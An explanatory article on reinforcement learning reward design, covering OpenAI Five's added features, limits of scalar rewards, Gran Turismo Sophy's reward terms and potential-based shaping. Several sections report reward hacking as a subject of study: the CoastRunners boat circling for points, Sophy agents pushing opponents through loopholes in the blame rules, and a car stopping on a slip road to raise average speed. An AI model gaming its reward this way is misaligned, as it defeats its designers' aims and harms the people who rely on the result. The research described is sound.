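# Why rewards for complex behaviour are hard to design, and why retrained agents can ignore new features of their environment

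## How an agent learns from reward, and what it means to add a feature

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error rather than by being shown the correct move. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that gets a higher total score. Everything outside the agent's decision-making is the *environment*, including the robot body or game character it controls. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play board games and video games, run industrial heating and cooling, and control the plasma in fusion experiments.

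People still have to design the reward, and the environment usually changes after training begins. Why is the reward so hard to design when the behaviour has many parts? And if a new feature is added to the environment and training resumes or starts over, when does the agent fail to use it?

### States, rewards and returns

The *state* is the complete description of the environment at a given time step. At every step, the agent receives an *observation*, which may cover only part of the state, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the *reward function*, a rule that people have written, returns a number.

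A delivery robot starts on square 0 of an office corridor with a parcel, and the recipient's door is on square 10. The robot can step left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door, which ends the attempt, and 0 for every other step. The state is the robot's position and anything else that matters, such as whether there is a trolley on square 7. A robot whose camera reaches one square ahead observes only part of the state.

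The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In most current systems a neural network plays this part: observations go in, and a probability for each action comes out. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so as to raise the expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

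Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks straight to the door and receives its reward on the tenth step has a return from the start of $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. A robot that takes twenty steps has a return of about 0.14. The discount makes a fast delivery worth more than a slow one, even though the designer didn't include speed in the reward.

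The agent also learns a *value function*, which estimates the return it will get from a given situation. For a robot that always walks straight, the correct value is 1 on square 9, 0.9 on square 8 and 0.81 on square 7.

### How better-than-expected actions become more likely

One widespread family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, works directly on the policy's probabilities. The agent acts for a while with its current policy and records what happened. For each action, the algorithm compares the return that followed with the value function's estimate for the situation in which the agent took it. Then it changes the weights:

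$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(G_t - V(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ for a small step size. $V(s_t)$ is the value estimate, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. If the bracket is positive, the action did better than expected and becomes more likely; if it is negative, the action becomes less likely. Suppose the value estimate on square 5 is 0.2. The robot steps right and reaches the door in five steps, for a return of 0.66. The difference is +0.46, so stepping right from square 5 becomes more likely. If the robot had stepped left, wandered, and ended with a return of 0.05, the difference would have been −0.15, and stepping left from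 that square would have become less likely.

Only actions that the agent took appear in this formula. If the agent never tries an action, it never observes a return that shows what the action is worth. Agents therefore need *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they lead to.

Exploration is slow when the reward is *sparse*, meaning that it comes only with the final outcome, as in the corridor. An untrained robot steps left or right with equal probability, and a left step at the end wall leaves it where it is. The robot takes 110 steps on average to first reach the door. If the door is on square 100, the average rises to 10,100. Every reward is zero until the first delivery, so the robot has nothing to learn from.

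The robot's first successful trip of 110 steps includes at least fifty steps in the wrong direction, but it receives only a single reward, at the end. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is the problem of *credit assignment*. The value function helps because, once its estimates are roughly right, a drop in value immediately identifies a step to a worse square. But the robot has to learn those estimates, and early in training they are poor.

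Designers often shorten the wait with a *shaped reward*, which adds rewards for intermediate events. For example, if the robot gains 0.1 for each square it moves towards the door and loses 0.1 for each square it moves away, even its first step gives it feedback. But the robot now maximises something other than deliveries, which may change its best policy. Shaping theory studies which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

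### Dota 2 and OpenAI Five

Much of the evidence on both questions comes from OpenAI Five, a program that OpenAI trained between June 2018 and April 2019 to play the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five players meet on a square map, each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the opposing base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a game of about 45 minutes in which the agent makes roughly 20,000 decisions, while a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves. At each decision, a hero's copy of the network received some 16,000 values and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, and it could not see parts of the map away from its own team. The agent learned by *self-play*. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones,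 which kept it from forgetting how to beat strategies it had since dropped. OpenAI tracked its progress with TrueSkill, a rating system that infers skill from who beats whom. An agent that acts at random scores 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80% of games. A hand-written program that could defeat beginners scored around 105, and the version that beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019 scored 254. The ratings somewhat favour later versions, because every agent plays its rating games on the newest edition of Dota 2, on which the older ones never trained.

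The algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that restrains how far a single update can move the policy. Discounting matters a great deal in a game this long. Berner and colleagues convert the discount factor into a time horizon,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the game time per decision, 0.133 seconds. With $\gamma = 0.9993$ the horizon is about three minutes. At that setting a victory 20,000 decisions away weighs less than a millionth of its face value at the opening move. The team lengthened the horizon during training from 60 to 840 seconds, and even at 840 seconds the final win counts for only about 4% at the start of a 45-minute game. To make credit assignment easier they also used a shaped reward, with payments for such things as gaining gold and destroying buildings.

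### Four kinds of added feature

The standard theory assumes that the environment's rules and the reward function never change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, drops that assumption and studies an agent that faces one sudden change. OpenAI Five faced many, because its developers kept adding to what the agent could perceive and do, and Valve, the game's publisher, kept releasing new versions. After each major change, OpenAI edited the trained network to fit the new conditions, a process it called surgery, and continued training from there. The log of those changes includes a real example of each kind of *environment feature*.

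- **A new observation** gives the agent information that it lacked. In October 2018 OpenAI Five began to receive the timing of the return of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. The monster had been returning all along; only the agent's knowledge of it changed.
- **A new action** gives the agent a choice that it could not make before. In December 2018 it gained control of "buyback", which lets a player pay gold to bring a dead hero back at once. Until then a hand-written script had made that decision.
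- **A new object** is a thing in the world that the agent can meet or use, such as the Bottle and the Divine Rapier, two items that the developers added in October and November 2018.
- **A changed rule** alters what follows from actions or how the world behaves. Dota 2 version 7.20, which arrived in December 2018, altered the map, among much else.

In practice, new observations, new actions and changed rules come together. When the developers introduced an item, they also had to add an observation of it and an action to use it, and version 7.20 brought new items along with its new map. The three are still worth distinguishing because they affect the network differently. A new observation needs new inputs and a new action often needs new outputs, while a changed rule can leave the network's shape unchanged and alter only the results of familiar actions.

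*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a test bed of small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava. It changes the objects or the effects of actions, but keeps the number of actions and the size of the observations fixed. Balloch, Lin and colleagues also sort changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer, as when a door that took one key now takes two. A *delta* leaves the length the same, as when the door takes a different key. A *shortcut* makes it shorter, as when the door no longer needs a key.

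If an agent has already learned to fetch the key and the door now needs two keys, or a different key, the old policy fails, the return drops, and training has an error to correct. If the door is unlocked instead, the old policy works as well as before. Balloch and colleagues point out that an agent that does not explore after such a change may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. The value function learned its estimates from trips with the key, so as long as the agent keeps making those trips, its returns match the estimates and don't reveal that it is missing anything.

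### Why an agent leaves a feature alone

Suppose that an engineer adds three things to the delivery robot, retrains it, and finds that it ignores all of them.

One feature is the outdoor temperature. It has no bearing on the corridor, and no policy could use it to deliver parcels better, so the agent is right to ignore it.

Another is a slow gear for passing people. The office wants the robot to use it because staff dislike being startled. But the reward depends only on deliveries, so using the gear adds no reward and delays the next one. The robot has learned what the reward function specifies, and further training on the same reward will reinforce its habit of not using the gear.

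The last feature is a stiff hatch from square 1 to square 9, which opens only on the third consecutive push. A trip through the hatch takes five steps and gives a return of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the plain walk. But a robot that pushes once and then walks takes eleven steps and gets 0.35, and one that pushes twice before walking gets 0.31. Because one or two pushes give a lower return than none, the update makes pushing rarer, and the robot may settle into walking past the hatch for good without ever learning that it is a shortcut.

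Only the hatch is an *unused feature* in the strict sense, because the trained agent leaves it alone even though using it well would raise its return. The engineer can delete the temperature reading, but must rewrite the reward to get the robot to use the slow gear, and must change the training, for instance its exploration, to get the robot through the hatch.

Researchers who analyse decisions with causal diagrams have defined usefulness exactly. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), an observation has *value of information* if the decision-maker would benefit from knowing it before choosing. *Agent Incentives* (2021) formalises this by comparing the best expected utility attainable with the observation to the best attainable without it. *Value of control* is the equivalent for things that the agent might set for itself. Either comparison needs a measure of utility, and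 it is useful to make it twice, once with what the designer wants and once with the return that the written reward produces. The temperature reading adds nothing on either measure. The slow gear helps on the designer's measure but not on the return, and the hatch helps on both.

Anyone can work out the best policy for the corridor by hand, but nobody can do so for Dota 2, so it is sometimes impossible to say why an agent does not use a feature. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, and its designers gave it a "delay" setting that let it choose the exact frame. Berner and colleagues report that the agent did not learn to use the setting, and that acting at the first opportunity worked better. They compared this with the use the agent had learned to make of the setting, so the best possible use remains unknown. A delay of a few thirtieths of a second may make no difference, or it may help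 a little in rare situations that the agent did not learn to recognise during training.

Buyback is a clearer case because the developers could compare the agent with a script. When they first handed the decision to the agent without a gradual transition, it used buyback less effectively than the script had, so there was a better way to use it that the agent hadn't yet found.

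## Why an aim with many parts resists being written as one number

The office that owned the delivery robot wanted prompt parcel deliveries and calm staff, but the robot's reward function covered only the deliveries. According to the *reward hypothesis*, one number per step could have covered both. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the hypothesis in 2004, writing that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. His 2018 textbook with Andrew Barto repeats the claim, and most work on reinforcement learning assumes it.

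Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a person's ranking of histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. The ranking also covers gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. It has to satisfy five axioms, and the first four come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

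- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a discount between 0 and 1, and so never reverses their order.

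Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ reproduce it through the score

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is the next step and $h$ is the rest of the history. This is the return from the previous section, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The reward here is *Markov*, which means that it depends only on the latest step and not on anything the agent did earlier.

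The axioms allow a person to care about any number of things. Bowling and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that should balance safety, timeliness and energy use. If its owner can state consistent exchange rates, such as two minutes of delay for each kilowatt-hour saved, a weighted sum of the three measures can serve as the reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly argues that the hypothesis fails for living things because of the form of some of their drives, not because they have many.

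### Goals that no reward function can express

Some sensible instructions break an axiom. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that whether tasks are stated as sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, or rankings of trajectories, there are some that no Markov reward function can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. The agent may choose any direction if it keeps to it, but a reward for going north from one square cannot depend on whether the agent went north from the previous square.

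A case with two states and two actions takes only a little algebra. Let a security robot walk back and forth for ever between gate A and gate B, starting at A. At each gate it can check the lock or photograph the fence. The owner wants one gate to get each job and does not mind which. Write $a_L$ and $a_P$ for the rewards that the two jobs earn at gate A, and $b_L$ and $b_P$ for the rewards at gate B. A policy that does job $i$ at A and job $j$ at B has the value

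$$V_{ij} = \frac{a_i + \gamma\, b_j}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The acceptable policies are $LP$ and $PL$. Whatever the four rewards are,

$$V_{LP} + V_{PL} = V_{LL} + V_{PP}$$

because each side contains every reward exactly once. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both beat the two unacceptable ones. If the designer sets $a_L$ and $b_P$ to 1 and the others to 0, $LP$ becomes the best of the four policies and $PL$ the worst.

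The last axiom fails because the better job at gate B depends on what the robot did at gate A, so a different first step can reverse which of two histories is preferred. Bowling and colleagues point to a remedy from later work by Abel's group, enlarging the state. If the robot's state includes its previous job, a reward of 1 for doing a different job from last time expresses the owner's wish.

Such cases also arise outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward function could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, but the designer has to supply the acceptable policies and an exact model of the environment. A task may have a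 suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who adds a feature to an environment may need a new reward even though the task is the same. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) interprets the impossibility result as a limit of Markov reward as a notation for goals.

Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose the taxi must earn as much as it can while averaging no more than one hard stop per trip. A steady style of driving makes one hard stop and earns 8, a reckless style makes two and earns 10, and a gentle style makes none and earns 5. Steady is better than reckless because reckless breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi tosses a coin before each trip and drives gently on heads. Driving recklessly on tails averages one hard stop and earns 7.5, while driving steadily on tails averages half a stop and earns 6.5, so reckless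 is now better. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward maximised in expectation can reproduce it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives or with an attitude to risk.

An absolute priority breaks continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a "safety first" preference, under which a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. No finite penalty can produce this preference. If a crash carries a penalty of $P$ and a shortcut earns a reward of $g$, the agent takes the shortcut whenever the chance of a crash is below roughly $g/P$. Raising $P$ lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if the second is compared only when the first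 is tied. But this preference would keep a taxi in the garage if driving added any risk. Most owners would accept a tiny risk to make the journey. A single number can then work, but the owner has to choose $P$.

### Gran Turismo Sophy's reward

Even when a suitable reward exists, someone has to find it. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds the reward from a ranking that obeys the axioms, but nobody has written down such a ranking for a sport with human judges. The research company Sony AI faced this problem when it trained an agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, to race against people in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation 4 driving game made by Polyphony Digital. The agent set its steering and its throttle or brake ten times a second.

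In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe the reward as a hand-tuned weighted sum, $R = \sum_k w_k R_k$. The sum has eight terms, and the team used seven of them on any one track.

| Term | Amount at each step, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line; zero while the car is off course |
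| Off course | Minus the time off course, times speed squared (on the Sarthe track, times speed) |
| Wall | Minus the time in contact with a wall, times speed squared |
| Tyre slip (not on Sarthe) | Minus the sum, over four tyres, of slip ratio times slip angle |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent; negative for metres lost |
| Any collision | −1 for contact with another car, whoever is at fault |
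| Rear-end | Minus the squared difference in velocity from a car that the agent hits from behind |
| Unsporting collision (Sarthe only) | −1 for hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or for contact in a bend unless an opponent ran into the agent from behind |

None of the terms in Sophy's reward is for finishing first. Sophy made a decision every 0.1 seconds with a discount factor of 0.9896, which gives a horizon of about 9.6 seconds by the formula in the previous section. A reward at the end of a race lasting many minutes would therefore have had almost no influence on how the agent drove the first lap. The reward for progress along the track serves as a substitute, and the agent receives it at every step.

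The terms come in different units. A car at 200 km/h covers 5.6 metres in one 0.1-second step and earns 5.6 for progress. If it spends that step off course, the unweighted penalty is 0.1 × 200², or 4,000, assuming time is counted in seconds. At 300 km/h, the penalty is 9,000. The weights have to bring these quantities into proportion. The squared speeds also made the value function's training unstable, so the team had to cap the size of the updates.

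The off-course penalty exists because a driver can gain time by cutting corners. Wurman and colleagues measured its effect by training agents without it for solo laps of the Maggiore track. With the full reward, the agents averaged 114.47 seconds and stayed within the course boundaries on 98% of laps. Without the off-course penalty, they were slower, averaging 115.07 seconds, and stayed within bounds on 90% of laps. That 0.6-second difference is large for this track, where Sophy beat one of the world's best drivers by about 0.2 seconds. A version with a fixed penalty per step took more than 130 seconds, which suggests how much the agent depended on detailed feedback.

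### Why progress alone taught the agent to follow

Fast progress is the whole task on an empty track but only part of it in a race, and agents rewarded only for progress learned to sit behind a fast opponent. A rough calculation shows why. If a successful pass gains ten metres and a crash loses five seconds, or about 280 metres at 200 km/h, trying to pass raises expected progress only when the chance of crashing is below about one in thirty. Following gives nearly the same progress with much less risk, so it was the better choice under that reward.

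The passing term rewarded the agent a second time for the metres it gained on an opponent. It applied to cars up to 20 metres behind the agent and 40 metres ahead. Wurman and colleagues tested it in races between two teams of four cars, in which a score of 19.5 is a tie. Against a slightly weaker Sophy team, the full version scored 19.73 and a version without the passing term scored 14.88, the largest drop among the changes they tried in that test.

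The term is negative when an opponent gains ground, because otherwise the agent could let a car through, pass it again, and collect the bonus repeatedly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes an earlier loop of this kind in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose is called *reward hacking*.

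Sophy's passing term removed the loop but may have biased the agent towards passes that do not last. Wurman and colleagues report that Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when the opponent had enough road left to use the slipstream and pass back. With Sophy's discount, gaining ten metres now counts for 10, while losing them five seconds later counts for only about −6, so a short-lived pass can still earn a net reward. Wurman and colleagues do not attribute the habit to the discount, and the agent may instead have had trouble predicting the counter-attack.

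### The problem of collisions

Racing rules allow some contact between cars and penalise the rest. Human judges, called stewards, review each incident and consider its context, including what happened to the cars afterwards. The agent received data from the game showing that contact had occurred, but not who was at fault.

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) recounts how the team arrived at the collision terms. In the first tests against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, the agent received a penalty for every collision. It drove too cautiously, sometimes braking near opponents and giving way when they approached. The penalty applied even when an opponent ran into the agent, so keeping away from other cars was a good way to avoid it. To demonstrate the effect, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited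 for the other cars to go by, and then drove on alone.

The team next tried penalising only the collisions the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled examples, so they wrote rules by hand, using the data they had and conversations with stewards. Every version left loopholes, and the agents learned to hit opponents in ways the rules did not count as their fault. Just over a week before Sophy's first public event in July 2021, the agents were pushing opponents out of the way and blocking aggressively. The testers warned that such driving would get the agents thrown out of the event.

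In the week that remained, the team switched to a combination of penalties, a small one for any contact and larger ones for contact that was clearly the agent's fault. The small penalty has no exceptions, so the agent gains nothing by arranging a collision that looks like someone else's mistake. Because it is small, the agent can still race close to other cars. The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the speed difference, so hitting a car at 20 km/h above its speed is penalised sixteen times as heavily as hitting it at 5 km/h above. On Sarthe, where the cars are fastest, raising the any-collision penalty had again made the agent timid, so the team added the unsporting-collision term there instead.

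Wurman and colleagues later removed parts of this design to see what each contributed. Agents trained without the any-collision penalty, or with no collision penalties at all, became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged both groups far too unsporting.

But the reward only partly explains why the final agent was not timid. Sony AI also credits larger networks, a better learning algorithm, more varied practice, and a better description of nearby cars. An early version of that description gave the agent only the distance to any car along each of a set of rays. There were gaps between the rays, and the description didn't include speed. The final version listed the cars ahead and behind in order, with their positions, velocities and accelerations. An agent that can't tell whether the car in front is slowing down has good reason to keep its distance. As the agent became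 more skilled, driving close became less dangerous, and the same kind of penalty no longer made it avoid its opponents.

### The same reward with different opponents

Sony AI tested how training opponents affect agents by keeping the reward fixed and changing whom the agents raced. It trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them on Sarthe against the version of Sophy that had competed in October 2021.

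Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions, because those drivers did not expose them to enough variety. Agents trained against aggressive, accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually meant a collision, so they kept away and were uncompetitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents from earlier experiments did best on both scores and collisions. The same penalty for contact therefore produced recklessness, avoidance or fair racing, depending on what the agent had learned to expect from other cars.

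This is also why Sophy could not rely on the plain self-play that worked well for OpenAI Five. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than a copy of the agent would. An agent that has raced only copies of itself will not expect this, so it will hit the back of the human's car and be penalised. Besides varying the opponents, the team had the agent practise rare but important situations.

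### The 2021 races

On 2 July 2021 Sophy won solo time trials against three leading players, one on each track. In the team races that day, four copies of Sophy raced against four of the best drivers in Japan, and the humans won by 86 points to 70. The new collision terms had at least kept the agents in the competition. The agents received two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans one penalty.

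The rematch took place on 21 October 2021, with the same human drivers, cars and tracks. Sophy won by 104 to 52, and its cars took the top two places in every race. Since the first match, the team had enlarged the network, improved the training and the opponents, and made small changes to the rewards, so the change in score doesn't measure the effect of the reward changes alone. The final reward also didn't prevent all bad contact. On Sarthe, Sophy's cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

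The team also used human judgement to choose the final agent. Policies continued to vary after their overall performance had stopped improving, and one might be slightly better at slipstream passes but slightly worse at a tight sequence of bends. The team first narrowed thousands of saved policies to those with the best trade-offs between lap time, collisions and leaving the course. A committee then studied test results and videos, held tournaments between the candidates, and asked test drivers for their opinions, which could reveal things that the weighted sum had missed. For Sarthe, the committee chose two policies, one for the crowded first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest.

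Sophy has been a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 since November 2023, and version 3.0 followed in December 2025, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). Research on its reward has moved towards automation. After CoastRunners, one remedy OpenAI proposed was having people evaluate the agent's behaviour. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave much of that job to AI models. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several candidate reward functions. After agents have trained on the most promising ones, a model that can interpret video compares the agents in pairs and picks the best. A person comments on the winner, and the cycle repeats.

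With one car on one track, the method produced agents competitive with Sophy from a deliberately vague description, a substantial change from writing and adjusting every term by hand. But the resulting reward is still a weighted sum, and someone or something still has to watch the agent and judge its driving. Ma and colleagues chose comparisons because a numerical measure of success can be as hard to design as the reward itself.

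### When a higher reward means a worse result

The follower, the rammer and the boat all had rewards that agreed with the designer's aim in some situations and not in others. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, which the agent maximises. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under the two. The pair is *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

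$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, there is some change of policy that improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth twice as much. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's preference between two policies, provided each policy either definitely cleans a given room or definitely doesn't.

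That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Cleaning the kitchen and then tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic is worth 1.5 to the owner on average, while cleaning only the attic is worth 1. But the proxy gives the coin-toss plan 0.5 on average and the attic-only plan 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A designer who leaves out something that matters therefore cannot guarantee that the proxy is unhackable just by choosing the omission carefully.

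The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, whether or not training would find it, and a trivial loss counts as much as a disaster. The definition also counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, which an agent is unlikely to discover. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, which starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy had. By this definition, an imperfect reward can still be worth using.

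In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether agents actually find the harmful changes. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy and scored them with the true reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as network size increased, and in four of these the fall was sudden and came with a new kind of behaviour.

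One case concerned cars joining a motorway. The true aim included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks slowed the traffic slightly and let the controlled car merge, whereas larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to make room, so average speed rose even though the stopped car made no progress.

The results also hint that giving the right terms the wrong weights does less harm than other flaws. Four proxies had this flaw, and only one of them did worse as networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only part of the road, and four of them did worse. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, and wrong weights can still do harm. On Riverraid, a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement first improved the true reward and then reduced it as training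 continued.

A proxy can cause trouble even when it correlates positively with the true reward. The two were positively correlated in most of the environments, even among cases where hacking occurred. The correlation was weaker for trained agents than for agents early in training, so checking it only at the start would have overstated how closely the proxy tracked the true reward.

More capable agents sometimes did better. On a Riverraid proxy that rewarded survival and discouraged shooting, larger networks flew better, lived longer and scored more points in the real game. Greater skill also let Sophy race close to other cars despite the penalty for any collision. Greater ability brings an agent closer to the behaviour that earns the most reward. Sophy had been timid partly because it drove poorly, so practice helped. The car on the slip road, however, stopped because its reward favoured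 stopping, and a better algorithm would only have made it stop more reliably.

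## Extra rewards that speed up learning, and how they distort it

Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards for events on the way to the final outcome, such as a step towards the door or the destruction of an enemy tower, so that it gets feedback sooner. However, the behaviour that collects the most extra reward may be a poor way to reach that outcome.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

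The obvious fix is to make the penalty for moving away equal to the reward for approaching, as the corridor reward in the first section did with its 0.1 per square. Discounting upsets that balance slightly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that steps right and then left gains 0.1 and loses only 0.9 × 0.1, a net gain of 0.01 each time. This gain is too small to matter in the corridor, but a guarantee that covers every task requires removing it.

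### Extra rewards that cancel along a path

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which should be higher for more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

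To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, discounting each one as the return does:

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr]+\gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr]+\dots$$

The opening bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the next one subtracts it again. The same happens to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and to every later potential except the last, which leaves

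$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards change a policy's return only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent does not choose where it starts, so this change is the same for every policy and their ranking stays the same. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal too.

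Suppose a cyclist can ride from A to B to C, which are three, two and one blocks from the goal, and a side street leads from C back to A. The discount factor is 0.9. One designer gives an extra reward of 1 for each block the cyclist moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. Another bases the extra reward on potentials of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C, and 0 for the goal, where the ride ends.

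| Move | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 3 = −2.1 |
| C to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Discounted total of endless laps | 7.0 | −1 |
| Discounted total of A, B, C, goal | 2.7 | −1 |

Under the progress bonus, endless laps give a higher total reward than riding to the goal unless the reward for reaching the goal is more than about 5.3. Under the potential-based reward, two of the three moves in a lap still give a positive reward, but the third gives a penalty larger than those two rewards combined. The laps and the direct ride both total −1, the negative of A's potential, so they differ only in the reward for reaching the goal.

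The potential at the goal must be zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With these potentials, the last move earns $100 + 10\gamma$ in the first case and $1000\gamma$ in the second, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero removes the problem. Grześ extends the rule to any state in which a training episode stops, including when a time limit ends it.

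Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, no other form of extra reward is certain to preserve the best policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the underlying transformation to Porteus in 1975, and add that the converse depends on an assumption about the environment's possible transitions. A designer who knows the environment well may therefore find other extra rewards that preserve the best policy there.

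The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. In the corridor, that value is 0.590 on square 4, 0.656 on square 5 and 0.729 on square 6. With these values as potentials, a step right from square 5 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656, which is zero, while a step left earns −0.125. Each step's reward shows whether the step was a mistake, so the agent no longer has to wait for the parcel to arrive.

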